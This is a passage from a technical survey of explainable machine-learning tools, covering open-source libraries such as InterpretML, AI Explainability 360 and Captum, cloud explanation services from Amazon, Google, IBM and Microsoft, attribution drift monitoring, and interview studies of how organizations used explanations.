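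The tool takes its counterfactuals from the dataset instead of generating them, as Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) note in *The Language Interpretability Tool*. It would therefore compare the refused applicant with a similar applicant whom the model approved. Such a person is possible, unlike some of DiCE's suggestions, but in a small dataset the nearest approved applicant may differ in many ways.

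The company Seldon released Alibi in 2019. The library implements anchors, several kinds of counterfactual explanation, IBM's method for finding pertinent positives and negatives, integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP, and Tree SHAP.

### InterpretML and the explainable boosting machine

Microsoft's InterpretML, first released in May 2019, includes both glassbox models and methods for explaining black-box models. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) gave every method the same commands and style of plot so that users could compare them. For LIME and SHAP, the library calls the original packages instead of rewriting them.

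Its most important addition was a model, the explainable boosting machine (EBM):

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a constant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the link function g converts a probability to log-odds. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a table for a pair of features. In the bank's formula, all the curves are straight lines, but an EBM could learn that debt lowers the prediction only slightly up to 20 thousand and much more after that.

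Training starts with flat curves. The algorithm fits a small tree to the current errors using income alone and adds a tiny fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It then does the same for debt and job tenure, and repeats the cycle many times. Each tree in this part of an EBM uses only one feature, so all the trees for debt add up to a single curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. Ordinary boosted trees are hard to read because they mix features within a tree. The tiny steps keep the order of the features from mattering, so when two features are closely related, the model doesn't assign the whole effect to one just because it came first.

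The sickness score shows why the pair terms matter. Suppose the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, and every term averages zero. The constant is then 3. Fever adds ½ if present and subtracts ½ if absent, and so does cough. The pair term is −2 for patients with both symptoms or neither, and +2 for patients with only one. A patient with both symptoms scores

3 + ½ + ½ − 2 = 2

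With the same four combinations as its background, SHAP gives each symptom −½, because it adds half of the pair term to each symptom's own effect. The EBM's explanation has three numbers instead of two and shows that the symptoms work against each other. It is also exact, because the model adds up these same numbers to make its prediction.

An EBM can't represent interactions among three or more features, so it could be less accurate than ordinary boosted trees. Nori and colleagues compared the EBM with four other models on five datasets, using AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

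| Dataset (records) | EBM | XGBoost | LightGBM | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (303) | 0.916 | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| Breast cancer (569) | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| Telecom churn (7,043) | 0.851 | 0.850 | 0.835 | 0.824 | 0.804 |
| Adult income (32,561) | 0.928 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.903 | 0.907 |
| Credit fraud (284,807) | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.685 | 0.950 | 0.979 |

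The EBM is best or tied for best on four of the five datasets. But on breast cancer and credit fraud, plain logistic regression does at least as well, so those results provide little evidence about whether an EBM can replace a complex model. The heart disease dataset is so small that the differences between models could be due to chance. The churn and income results are the most useful because the EBM clearly beats logistic regression on both and does about as well as boosted trees.

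Nori and colleagues ran every model with its default settings, whereas a company would normally tune its models before comparing them. LightGBM scored 0.685 on credit fraud, far below logistic regression, probably because its settings were unsuitable. The EBM was slower to train than similar methods but among the fastest at making predictions.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) repeats the earlier claim that explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are comparable in accuracy to XGBoost and random forests. However, their curves and tables can be hard to trust. Shree Charran R (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, reports that EBMs can include spurious interactions with redundant features, and that one feature can dominate all the pair terms. Thirty features have 435 possible pairs, so the algorithm's choice of pairs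 affects what a reader sees. In the paper's tests, changing how the algorithm selects features improved accuracy and stability on three datasets.

### AI Explainability 360

IBM's AI Explainability 360, released in August 2019, started with eight methods, and neither LIME nor SHAP was among them. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue that a regulator, a developer and a refused applicant need different explanations. They arrange the methods in a small decision tree of questions. Does the user want to understand the data or the model? One prediction or the whole model? Would features or similar cases help more? Their example is a bank:

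| Person | What the person wants to know | Path through the tree | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Whether the model treated similar applicants alike | One prediction, similar cases | ProtoDash |
| Refused applicant | What to change before applying again | One prediction, features | Contrastive explanations (pertinent positives and negatives) |
| Executive | Whether the model is sensible overall | Whole model, surrogate | ProfWeight |

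ProfWeight uses a complex network to reweight the training records, then retrains a simple model on them. The library also has two methods that learn readable rules directly from data, a version of contrastive explanations for complex images, and a method that learns high-level features of images. Some branches of the tree have no method in the library. For example, Arya and colleagues include a branch for interactive explanations, in which the user can ask follow-up questions, but the library covers only static explanations.

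The least familiar method is TED, which learns explanations from examples. Each training record needs an explanation as well as a label, and the model predicts both. Since no such dataset was available, Arya and colleagues made one with 10,000 fictional employees and 25 rules for who might leave, for example because their pay isn't competitive. Unlike a list of SHAP values, TED's explanations use the language of a personnel department. But the method learns what an expert would say about a case, which may not match how the model reached its prediction.

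Turning research into a library also changed some of the algorithms. One rule-learning method originally needed a solver such as CPLEX, which many users couldn't afford. Arya and colleagues replaced the solver with a faster approximate search. The new version performs worse than the original but better than earlier rule learners.

They also added feature scores to ProtoDash, because its output was hard for less experienced users to interpret. The score for a feature is

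θ = exp(−|x − x′| / σ)

where x is the applicant's value, x′ is the prototype's and σ is the feature's standard deviation. If the applicant owes 30, the prototype owes 25 and σ is 10, debt scores 0.61. If both have spent five years in the job, job tenure scores 1, the maximum, even if the bank's model ignores it. The library calls these scores feature importance, but they measure only how alike two people are.

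AI Explainability 360 includes two measures of explanation quality. One, faithfulness, replaces one feature at a time with a base value, records the model's confidence, and checks whether the features with the highest scores cause the largest drops. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's "1 OR 1" example, replacing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so the measure would find no change and the correlation it relies on would be undefined.

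By 2021 the library had ten methods. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) lists the additions as LIME and SHAP, with code taken from the original packages.

### Captum and the Language Interpretability Tool

Facebook released Captum in October 2019 for neural networks written in PyTorch, its deep-learning framework. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2020) divides the library's methods into three groups. Primary attribution explains the output in terms of the inputs, which is what LIME and SHAP do. Layer attribution explains the output in terms of the units in a hidden layer, and neuron attribution explains one hidden unit in terms of the inputs.

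Suppose a tiny credit network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(debt − ½ × income), and gives a score of 50 − 0.8h. For an applicant who earns 40 and owes 30, h is 10 and the score is 42. Integrated gradients with baselines of zero gives:

| Type | What it explains | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The score's fall from 50 to 42 | Income +16, debt −24 |
| Layer | The score's fall from 50 to 42 | Hidden unit −8 |
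| Neuron | The hidden unit's rise from 0 to 10 | Income −20, debt +30 |

The entire effect passes through the hidden unit, so multiplying the neuron attributions by −0.8 gives the primary attributions. A real layer may have thousands of units, and layer attribution can identify the few worth examining, but it doesn't show what they represent. The formula makes that obvious in this example, but in a trained network someone has to work it out.

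Captum provides integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, versions of SHAP and several methods that perturb the input, all with similar commands. It also splits large jobs across multiple GPUs. For one image on the VGG19 network, integrated gradients with 2,990 steps took 42 seconds on one GPU and 15 seconds on eight.

Like IBM's library, Captum has two quality measures. Maximum sensitivity is the largest relative change in the attributions when the input changes slightly. Infidelity compares the change in output that the attributions predict with the actual change:

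infidelity = E[(I · Φ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

where I is a random perturbation, Φ holds the attributions and F is the network. On six short film reviews, infidelity was 0.00 every time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the perturbations were tiny. If they hardly changed the output, attributions of zero for every word would have scored about as well.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) later applied the library to models that write text.

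Google's Language Interpretability Tool, published in 2020, runs in a web browser and lets users view attributions and edit the input text. Tenney and colleagues used it to check how a sentiment classifier handles the word "not". The classifier was right on all 56 test sentences containing the word. For a review calling a film "not the ultimate" gangster movie of its kind, the attributions highlighted "not" and "ultimate", so they tested edits to those two words. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive.

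Another example involves a model that works out whom a pronoun refers to. When the pronoun referred to someone in a male-dominated occupation, the model was right for 83 percent of male pronouns and 37.5 percent of female ones. This finding came from comparing groups of sentences, without using attribution.

The tool works with any model that Python can call, but methods that need access to the network's internals, such as integrated gradients, require extra code. In 2020 it could handle about 10,000 examples at once.

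### Two to twenty-five times as popular

GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark a project, are the easiest figures to compare. Maksymiuk and colleagues recorded them in March 2021. Later counts are available from the *shap* page of a Python package leaderboard, Ecosyste.ms, and an older Ecosyste.ms page titled *interpretable machine learning*.

| Library | Stars in March 2021 | Later count |
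|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 12,083 | 25,076 (May 2026) |
| lime | 8,552 | 10,793 (undated) |
| InterpretML | 3,572 | 6,757 (January 2026) |
| DALEX | 796 | 1,422 (June 2025) |
| AI Explainability 360 | 787 | 923 (September 2021) |

The figure of 10,793 for lime comes from Ecosyste.ms' *anaconda.org : lime*. In March 2021, ELI5 had 2,323 stars, Skater 973 and iml 389.

SHAP leads on every measure, but by varying margins. It has a little over twice as many stars as lime, nearly five times as many dependent packages, and about 25 times as many downloads. code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*, an undated page from a French government catalogue, lists 298 packages that depend on SHAP, and the equivalent page for lime lists 64. The leaderboard counted 12.3 million downloads of SHAP in 30 days in May 2026, up from the 7.5 million a month that ClickHouse's *shap* showed a year earlier. DepScope's *lime* showed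 about 113,000 downloads a week for lime, or roughly half a million a month.

None of these numbers measures how many people use a library. People rarely remove a star when they stop using a library, so stars favour older projects. According to PyPI Stats, downloads can include copies made by mirrors and automated software tests. One company's tests may install the same package hundreds of times a day. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* shows how to count only downloads made with pip, the standard installer, but automated tests use pip too. Installing a package that depends on SHAP also counts as a download of SHAP, even if nobody uses it to explain a model.

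Download counts can also miss users. XGBoost and LightGBM compute SHAP values themselves, so their users may never install the SHAP library. The most downloaded of the 27 R packages, with 275,329 downloads, was smbinning, which Maksymiuk and colleagues admit may not look like an explainability package.

### Which projects are still active

SHAP is under active development. Version 0.51 came out in March 2026, 0.52 in May, and 0.54.1 in October. More than 30 people contributed for the first time in version 0.52.

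A March 2025 release of the SHAP library corrected wrong SHAP values for tree models with missing data. Version 0.45, released in March 2024, changed the results for models with several outputs from a list with one table per class to a single array. Before the change, `shap_values[1]` selected the second class, but it now selects the second record. An old script can therefore run without an error and plot the wrong values.

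In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *alibi by SeldonIO* listed InterpretML and the Language Interpretability Tool as updated within the previous week or so. Alibi's code had last changed about a year earlier. Captum now belongs to Meta's PyTorch organisation on GitHub. By March 2021, Skater had gone two and a half years without a release.

The lime package has had no release since June 2020. People still install it more than 100,000 times a week, but it contains none of the fixes to LIME that researchers have proposed since then.

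## Explanation services on cloud platforms

A company that uses the open-source libraries has to run the explanations itself, store the results and repeat the job whenever the model or the data changes. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that customers were joining packages with their own code and collecting screenshots for auditors. From 2018, cloud providers sold this work as a managed service. The customer registers a trained model and a baseline, requests explanations along with predictions, and gets back a number for each feature. The provider can store these numbers and alert the customer when they change.

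### One request, step by step

Suppose the bank runs its scoring model on SageMaker, Amazon's platform for training and running models, and has switched on Clarify, the platform's explanation service. The model has an endpoint, a web address that accepts an applicant's record and returns a score. The bank has given Clarify its average applicant as a baseline, someone who earns 50, owes 20 and has five years in the job.

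The refused applicant's record arrives, with an income of 40, a debt of 30 and the same five years. Clarify uses Kernel SHAP, so it makes copies that mix the applicant's values with the baseline's. Three features allow six mixtures, and the model scores them all:

| Values taken from the applicant | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 20 | 5 | 34 |
| Debt | 50 | 30 | 5 | 31 |
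| Years | 50 | 20 | 5 | 39 |
| Income and debt | 40 | 30 | 5 | 26 |
| Income and years | 40 | 20 | 5 | 34 |
| Debt and years | 50 | 30 | 5 | 31 |

Clarify fits its regression to these scores and to the scores of the average applicant (39) and this applicant (26). The result is −5 for income, −8 for debt and 0 for years in the job. The bank can log these values next to the applicant's score.

Six extra predictions take little compute, but real models have more features. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Synthetic dataset*, the default number of copies for n features is the smaller of 2ⁿ − 2 and 2n + 2,048. Ten features need 1,022 copies and twenty need 2,088. Beyond twelve features, each extra one adds only two copies, because Clarify samples the possible mixtures instead of trying them all. With twenty features, it tries about 0.2 percent of them.

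For each explanation, Clarify makes one prediction for every combination of a copy of the input and a baseline record. With twenty features and 100 baseline records, that is 208,800 predictions. If each takes a thousandth of a second, the explanation takes three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds for a single baseline record. AWS warns that a large job may not finish before the request times out, and suggests a smaller baseline or fewer samples. Customers who need live explanations therefore have a reason to use small baselines, although the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background records.

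Amazon SageMaker Clarify launched in December 2020 with batch jobs only. It has explained predictions on live endpoints since October 2022, as announced in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify now can provide near real-time explanations for ML predictions* (2022).

### The price of a batch

For a batch job, Clarify starts separate servers for the model, so that the extra requests don't slow down the service that real applicants are using. This adds three to five minutes. Hardt and colleagues measured the total time and cost on German credit records, which they duplicated to make larger datasets:

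| Records explained | Minutes on one machine | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | $0.13 |
| 10,000 | 90 | $0.71 |
| 100,000 | 811 | $6.43 |

At the largest size, each explanation cost less than a hundredth of a cent, but the job took more than 13 hours on one machine. Using two machines cut the time to 3 hours and 17 minutes and also lowered the cost, because the single-machine version had left some processor cores idle. Half of customers' explanation jobs took five minutes or less, and 99 percent finished within 103 minutes.

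Hardt and colleagues chose Kernel SHAP because it works on any model that returns a score and needs no access to the model's internals, although Tree SHAP would be much faster for boosted trees.

### IBM's two kinds of importance

IBM was the first of the four large providers to launch such a service. On 19 September 2018, IBM (2018) introduced cloud software that it said would detect bias automatically and explain decisions as they were made. *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2018) gave a loan denial as an example of a decision the software could inspect. A month later IBM announced AI OpenScale, which logged every prediction and could also handle models hosted on SageMaker or Microsoft's Azure, according to insideHPC's *IBM Unveils AI OpenScale to Accelerate Ai Adoption* (2018). SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision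 making* (2018) reported that the platform came out on 14 December. IBM now calls it Watson OpenScale.

A loan officer can look up a logged decision by its transaction ID and request an explanation. IBM's *Explaining transactions* describes two kinds. LIME typically uses 5,000 altered copies of the transaction. A contrastive explanation shows the smallest changes that would alter the outcome and the largest that would leave it the same.

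The two explanations use "importance" in nearly opposite senses. In LIME's explanation, an important feature strongly affects the prediction. In the contrastive explanation, IBM treats a feature as more important if it needs a larger change, so the top feature is the one to which the model is least sensitive. A loan officer who assumes the word means the same thing on both screens will misread one of them.

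Customers can also choose SHAP, for which they have to supply background data, according to IBM's *Configuring explainability*.

### Google Cloud

Google launched its Explainable AI service on 21 November 2019. Frey (2019), in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI*, described its main tool as measuring how much each factor contributes to a model's output. At first the service worked only with models built in TensorFlow, Google's deep-learning framework, and run on Google Cloud (BigDATAwire, *Real Progress Being Made in Explaining AI*, 2019). It later became Vertex Explainable AI and added support for scikit-learn and XGBoost models.

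Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* recommends different methods for different types of models and images. Sampled Shapley averages each feature's contribution over random orderings of the features and works on any model, including the combinations of trees and neural networks that Google's AutoML tool builds. Google recommends integrated gradients for neural networks, where sampled Shapley takes more computation than necessary. For images, it recommends XRAI for ordinary photographs and integrated gradients for low-contrast images such as X-rays.

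Vertex can also return the training examples whose internal representations in the network are most similar to that of an input. Google's example is a bird that a classifier mistook for a plane. The nearest training images were all dark silhouettes of planes, which suggested adding silhouettes of birds to the training data. Because the comparison uses the network's representations, the examples reveal something about the model as well as the data.

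In January 2022, Google made explanations generally available in BigQuery, its data warehouse. Cheng and Lin (2022), in *BigQuery Explainable AI now in GA*, show that users only have to replace the SQL function `ML.PREDICT` with `ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT`. In their example, a model predicts a taxi tip of $11.08, compared with $6.18 for an average ride, and the explanation attributes $2.54 of the difference to the total fare. They suggest using `ML.EXPLAIN_PREDICT` every time. For classifiers, the feature contributions add up to log-odds, as they do for XGBoost classifiers in the SHAP library.

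BigQuery explains forecasts differently, by splitting them into a trend, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. These are parts of the forecasting model itself, so reading the explanation is more like reading a glassbox model.

### Microsoft explains a copy

Microsoft first offered explanations in Azure Machine Learning through a Python package that it has since replaced, according to PyPI's *azureml-explain-model* page. Microsoft's later tools use the open-source package Interpret-Community. One of its explainers chooses a SHAP algorithm to suit the model, such as Tree SHAP for tree models, according to Interpret-Community's *Supported Models*.

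In December 2021, Microsoft introduced the Responsible AI dashboard, which combines explanations with fairness measures, error analysis and counterfactuals. The dashboard reached Azure in May 2022 (Microsoft, *Responsible AI Dashboard and Scorecard in Azure Machine Learning*, 2022), and Microsoft says it became generally available that November.

For tabular data, Microsoft trains a LightGBM model to imitate the customer's model, then runs Tree SHAP on the imitation. Once the imitation is trained, explanations require no further calls to the customer's model. The PyPI page for *azureml-interpret* describes this kind of explainer as faster but less accurate than Kernel SHAP.

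The attributions describe the copy, which can match the outputs of the bank's model while using different columns. If two columns in the bank's data are always equal and the bank's model uses only the first, a copy trained on the model's outputs could use either one and still match them. If it uses the second, Tree SHAP will attribute predictions to a column that the bank's model doesn't use. This is a problem because Microsoft recommends the dashboard for checking whether a model relies on sensitive features or on others closely correlated with them.

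For some image models, Microsoft also offers Guided Grad-CAM. Microsoft writes in its documentation that including guided backpropagation "ensures that the visualization is meaningful and interpretable". Adebayo and colleagues had found in 2018 that maps from Guided Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation barely change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

### Amazon's bias metrics

Clarify computes attributions and also measures bias. Most of its bias metrics need only counts. Disparate impact, for example, is the rate of positive predictions in a possibly disadvantaged group divided by the rate among everyone else. If the bank's model approves 30 of 100 applicants in that group and 60 of 100 others, the disparate impact is 0.5.

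Hardt and colleagues applied both kinds of analysis to a model trained on the German credit data. The model gave foreign workers favorable predictions at 0.73 times the rate of other applicants. The three features with the largest average SHAP values were having very little savings, the size of the loan and its duration. Someone who looked only at these features would have had no reason to suspect the gap. However, only about 3 percent of the applicants in the dataset were not foreign workers, so the ratio depends on very few people.

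In the first few months after launch, 64 percent of Clarify jobs computed attributions and 36 percent computed bias metrics. These shares are a poor measure of demand for explanations, because 54 percent of the explanation jobs came from Autopilot, an Amazon tool that automatically builds models and configures their explanations.

| Service | Methods | Models | Defaults | Limits stated by the provider |
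|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson OpenScale | LIME, SHAP, contrastive explanations | Tables, text and images, including models hosted elsewhere | 5,000 copies for LIME | LIME can't handle column names that contain "=" |
| Vertex Explainable AI | Sampled Shapley, integrated gradients, XRAI, similar examples | TensorFlow, scikit-learn, XGBoost and custom models; similar examples for TensorFlow only | Attribution drift alert at a distance of 0.3, checked every 24 hours | One explanation may not generalise; attributions are open to adversarial attack |
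| Responsible AI dashboard | Tree SHAP on an imitation; SHAP for text and images; gradient methods and random masking for some image models | Any tabular model; text and image models | LightGBM as the imitation | The imitation only approximates the original |
| SageMaker Clarify | Kernel SHAP, partial dependence, bias metrics | Any model that returns a score | Up to 2n + 2,048 copies per baseline record; drift alert below 0.90 | Explanations depend on the baseline; large requests may time out |

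Specialist companies sold similar tools. FICO (2018), best known for credit scores, announced an explainability toolkit a week before IBM's first launch. Zest AI extended integrated gradients to combinations of neural networks and decision trees, and generated documents that lenders could show to regulators. Arthur, which monitors models, built the open-source versions of LIME and SHAP into its platform.

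### Trust in the brochure, warnings in the manual

Frey's launch post for Google cautioned that attributions reflect the patterns a model has found and don't reveal fundamental relationships in the data. Google's marketing was bolder by June 2021, when *Why you need to explain machine learning models* (Lakshmanan, 2021) listed greater trust and the ability to "bust" biases among the benefits of explainability. The post cites a PwC survey in which 82 percent of chief executives believed that AI decisions must be explainable to be trusted. The survey shows that executives want explanations, but not that explanations help them trust the right models. Meanwhile, Google's documentation warns that attributions don't always show whether a problem comes from the model or from its training data.

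IBM promised explanations in "everyday business terms" and technology that would prevent bias automatically. In its documentation, however, the company says only that LIME's top features are the most important ones "in an ideal setting".

AWS's *Model Explainability* recommends explanations for building trust and meeting regulatory requirements. But AWS's *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* warns that the same prediction can get different explanations with different baselines, and calls the choice of baseline crucial. If the customer doesn't choose one for a batch job, Clarify derives it by clustering the data. A bank could therefore give an auditor an explanation that compares an applicant with a baseline no one at the bank chose. For live explanations, AWS's *ClarifyShapConfig* requires the customer to provide a baseline.

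Microsoft lists "consistency, accuracy, and fairness" among SHAP's properties. These properties describe how SHAP divides a prediction among features, and a fair division is not evidence that the model treats people fairly.

Andrew Moore, who then led Google Cloud's AI division, told the BBC after the 2019 launch that "the era of black box machine learning is behind us", as BigDATAwire reported. But in an interview for The Register's *Explain yourself, mister*, he said that explainability was "not a panacea" and that the tools were for knowledgeable data scientists.

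Moore also told The Register about a Google model that classified chest X-rays and performed better than the team had thought possible. When the team used the explanation tools on a positive diagnosis of lung cancer, they found that the model had learned to look for marks made by physicians. On many of the positive training images, a physician had lightly marked where the tumour seemed to be. Google pulled back the launch.

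This account comes from the company, which was promoting the product at the time, and Moore didn't say which method the team used. It is plausible, since a pen mark occupies one small area and would stand out on a saliency map, much as snow did in the husky experiment. But the team was already suspicious because the results were too good, so the account doesn't show that the tools would have exposed the marks to somebody who wasn't looking for a problem. A company also has little reason to tell reporters about faults that its tools missed.

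### Monitoring attributions for drift

After a model goes into use, its inputs may change. All four providers can track whether its attributions change too. Clarify ranks the features by their average attribution in the training data and again in live data, then compares the rankings with a score called NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain):

NDCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ Σ a(fᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

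Here a is a feature's attribution in the training data, fᵢ is the feature ranked i-th in training, and f′ᵢ is the one ranked i-th in live data. A score of 1 means the ranking hasn't changed, and Clarify raises an alert if the score is below 0.90.

AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* gives the example of a college admissions model whose training attributions are 0.70 for SAT score, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. The order is reversed in live data. The score's numerator is then 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715 and its denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040, so the score is 0.69 and Clarify raises an alert.

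Smaller changes can go undetected. If grades overtake SAT scores as the model's most influential feature and the rest of the order is unchanged, the score is 0.93 and there is no alert. If every live attribution falls to a tenth of its training value, the order stays the same and the score is a perfect 1.

IBM says it uses NDCG to measure the stability of its global explanations. According to Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring*, Microsoft does too, but it still labels its version a preview and advises against using previews in production.

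Google instead measures how far each feature's attributions have moved from their earlier distribution, so it can detect a change in size that doesn't affect the ranking. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* suggests tracking the sum of the attributions of related features, such as a loan's grade and purpose. It also states that attributions add up to the prediction, which is true only if the baseline's prediction is zero. For the bank's refused applicant, they add up to −13, while the score is 26.

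Attribution monitoring can catch changes that are invisible when each input is checked separately. The incomes and debts of a bank's borrowers might each look the same as last year, although the large debts now belong to the low earners. If the bank's model accounts for the interaction between income and debt, the attributions will shift. The bank can see the shift before it knows which borrowers will repay. But an alert doesn't necessarily mean the model has got worse, since Google lists seasonal changes in customer behaviour among the common causes. Explaining live records also takes many more predictions than checking their values.

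### Two withdrawals in 2026

Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will shut it down on 16 March 2027. It advises customers to consider open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME. Its deprecation notice doesn't cover BigQuery's explanation functions.

Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, along with Model Monitor, the SageMaker service that tracks drift. Existing customers can keep using both, but Amazon plans no new features. For generative models, AWS's *Clarify availability change* recommends Bedrock Evaluations, which scores a model's output for qualities such as accuracy and toxicity instead of attributing the output to inputs.

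Microsoft still documents the Responsible AI dashboard as a current tool. In March 2025, it removed an older tab that showed explanations for automatically built models, a moderator confirmed in Microsoft's *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025). Support for the first version of Azure's machine-learning software development kit ended on 30 June 2026, according to *Azure ML*, a help page from the software company Board. IBM still offers its service separately or as part of a larger product, watsonx.governance, according to IBM's *Watson OpenScale*.

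Amazon tells Clarify customers to install the SHAP library for attributions and calls it "the same engine", but the values may still change. A bank that called the library on an XGBoost classifier without background data would get path-dependent values in log-odds, whereas Clarify compares each applicant with a baseline and explains whatever score the endpoint returns. To keep its explanations comparable, the bank would have to use the same algorithm, baseline and output as it did with Clarify.

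## How organizations used the tools

By 2021, anyone with a trained model and a cloud account could get a score for each input feature. Information about who requested these scores and how they used them is harder to find, and it comes mostly from interviews, usually with people who build models.

### Fifty people at thirty organizations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organizations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools, and they described what they would want from such tools. The other thirty or so, at about twenty organizations, described how their organizations had used explanations.

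Fiddler Labs, a start-up selling explanation software, led the first set of interviews. Most of the organizations in the second set belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the field. Some interviewees were professors describing their consulting work, and one organization used a faster version of an algorithm that a co-author of the study had published. The study's main finding was that most explanations went to engineers and few reached the people affected by a decision. This is more believable because the sample probably overstates how much companies use explanations.

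Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples:

| Field | Model's task | Explanation | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Loan repayment | Feature attribution | Loan officers |
| Insurance | Risk assessment | Feature attribution | Risk analysts |
| Content moderation | Malicious reviews | Feature attribution | Content moderators |
| Finance | Cash distribution | Feature attribution | Engineers |
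| Facial recognition | Smile detection | Feature attribution | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Sentiment analysis | Feature attribution | Quality-assurance engineers |
| Healthcare | Access to Medicare | Counterfactuals | Engineers |
| Content moderation | Object detection | Smallest change that fools the model | Quality-assurance engineers |

These eight examples are a selection, so their proportions are only a rough guide. Six are feature attributions, and Shapley values were the most common kind in the study as a whole. Engineers are the audience in five of the examples, and no borrowers, policyholders or patients appear in the last column.

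The organizations judged explanations for the loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators by completeness, meaning whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. SHAP and integrated gradients are designed to meet this criterion however bad the model is, so they were almost certain to pass.

No interviewees reported deploying global methods, though some had studied them. This may partly reflect what people counted as deployment, since the study concentrated on local methods. In other interviews from the same year, data scientists commonly described ranking a model's features by importance, which is a global explanation.

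### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020). The interviews averaged 52 minutes. The researchers began with acquaintances who had dealt with interpretability at work, then asked them to suggest others. Seventeen participants were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so most of what the study reports about other staff is second-hand.

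Hong and colleagues distinguish three roles. Builders design and train models and connect them to the company's data. Breakers know the subject, the product or the law well enough to find problems with a model. Consumers use the model's output in their work. For the bank's scoring model, the builder would be a data scientist, the breaker a credit analyst or compliance officer, and the consumer a loan officer. The same person can have more than one role. The refused applicant has none of these roles, because the consumers in the study are mainly professionals, often at the company that built the model.

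Many interviewees valued explanations as a way for these groups to talk to each other. One data scientist in banking said that giving plots to the audit, legal and fair-lending teams had gradually won their trust and more freedom in choosing model types. A design manager worried about this kind of trust, because people who see their colleagues trusting a model tend to build on it without checking it.

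### Finding faults

The data scientists without tools mostly wanted help with debugging. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop. Hong's interviewees already had some experience with the tools. The data scientist in banking called LIME "highly volatile, depending on the seed" and found SHAP more consistent, but wouldn't say it was good enough. A consultant had learned to skip the top-ranked features, which were usually obvious, and look for something new in the fifth and sixth.

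One firm in Bhatt's study detected facial expressions in video of people driving. Its engineers used heatmaps to check that the smile detector relied on the mouth. On very small datasets, they could work out which videos the model had wrongly labelled as smiles, and why. They also found that a detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

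The method did not scale because an engineer can look through the heatmaps for one video but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps does not help, since a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a car window in the next. Average attributions are meaningful for a table of loans, where the debt column means the same thing for every applicant. The firm considered grouping similar heatmaps automatically, but someone would still have to label each group by hand. For drowsiness, it used separate networks to detect signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then fed their outputs into a simple model that was easy to interpret.

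Another organization's quality-assurance team used attributions to test a sentiment classifier and did not show them to anyone as explanations. The team wanted to know how few words it had to change in a forum post to flip the classifier's prediction, so it used gradients to rank the words by importance and changed the highest-ranked words first.

Debugging is the best-documented use, since both studies found it and the interviewees could describe particular faults. Engineers said they found explanations helpful, but neither study measured whether teams with explanations fixed more faults than teams without them.

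### Review before launch

Financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that every model had to pass an internal audit before deployment. The firms cited SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk management, which calls for evidence that a model is conceptually sound. They saw explanations as one way to provide that evidence.

The most detailed case involves a firm that helps financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. An institution's data scientists train a model until it is accurate enough, and its risk analysts run stress tests. The firm then generates Shapley values, and the analysts review them before launch to check that the model relies on the same features a person would.

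This review could catch an absurdity like the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". But because it takes human judgement as the standard, it could also count against a model that is accurate because it has found something people overlook. The firm complained that LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition. LIME's instability is a good reason to distrust it, but this mismatch is not, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look strange. Bhatt and colleagues give no example of a model that the analysts rejected after seeing its Shapley values.

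Some auditing happens before there is a model to explain. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues that builders and compliance staff design the features together. In heavily regulated industries, some teams also write a "model white paper" in which they define each feature and argue that using it poses no legal risk. An attribution method measures how much a model uses a feature, but can't establish whether the bank is allowed to use it.

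There is fairly good evidence that financial firms reviewed explanations in audits. Interviewees in both studies described similar procedures, and the firms had a regulatory reason to follow them. The evidence for other industries is much weaker.

### Help with a decision

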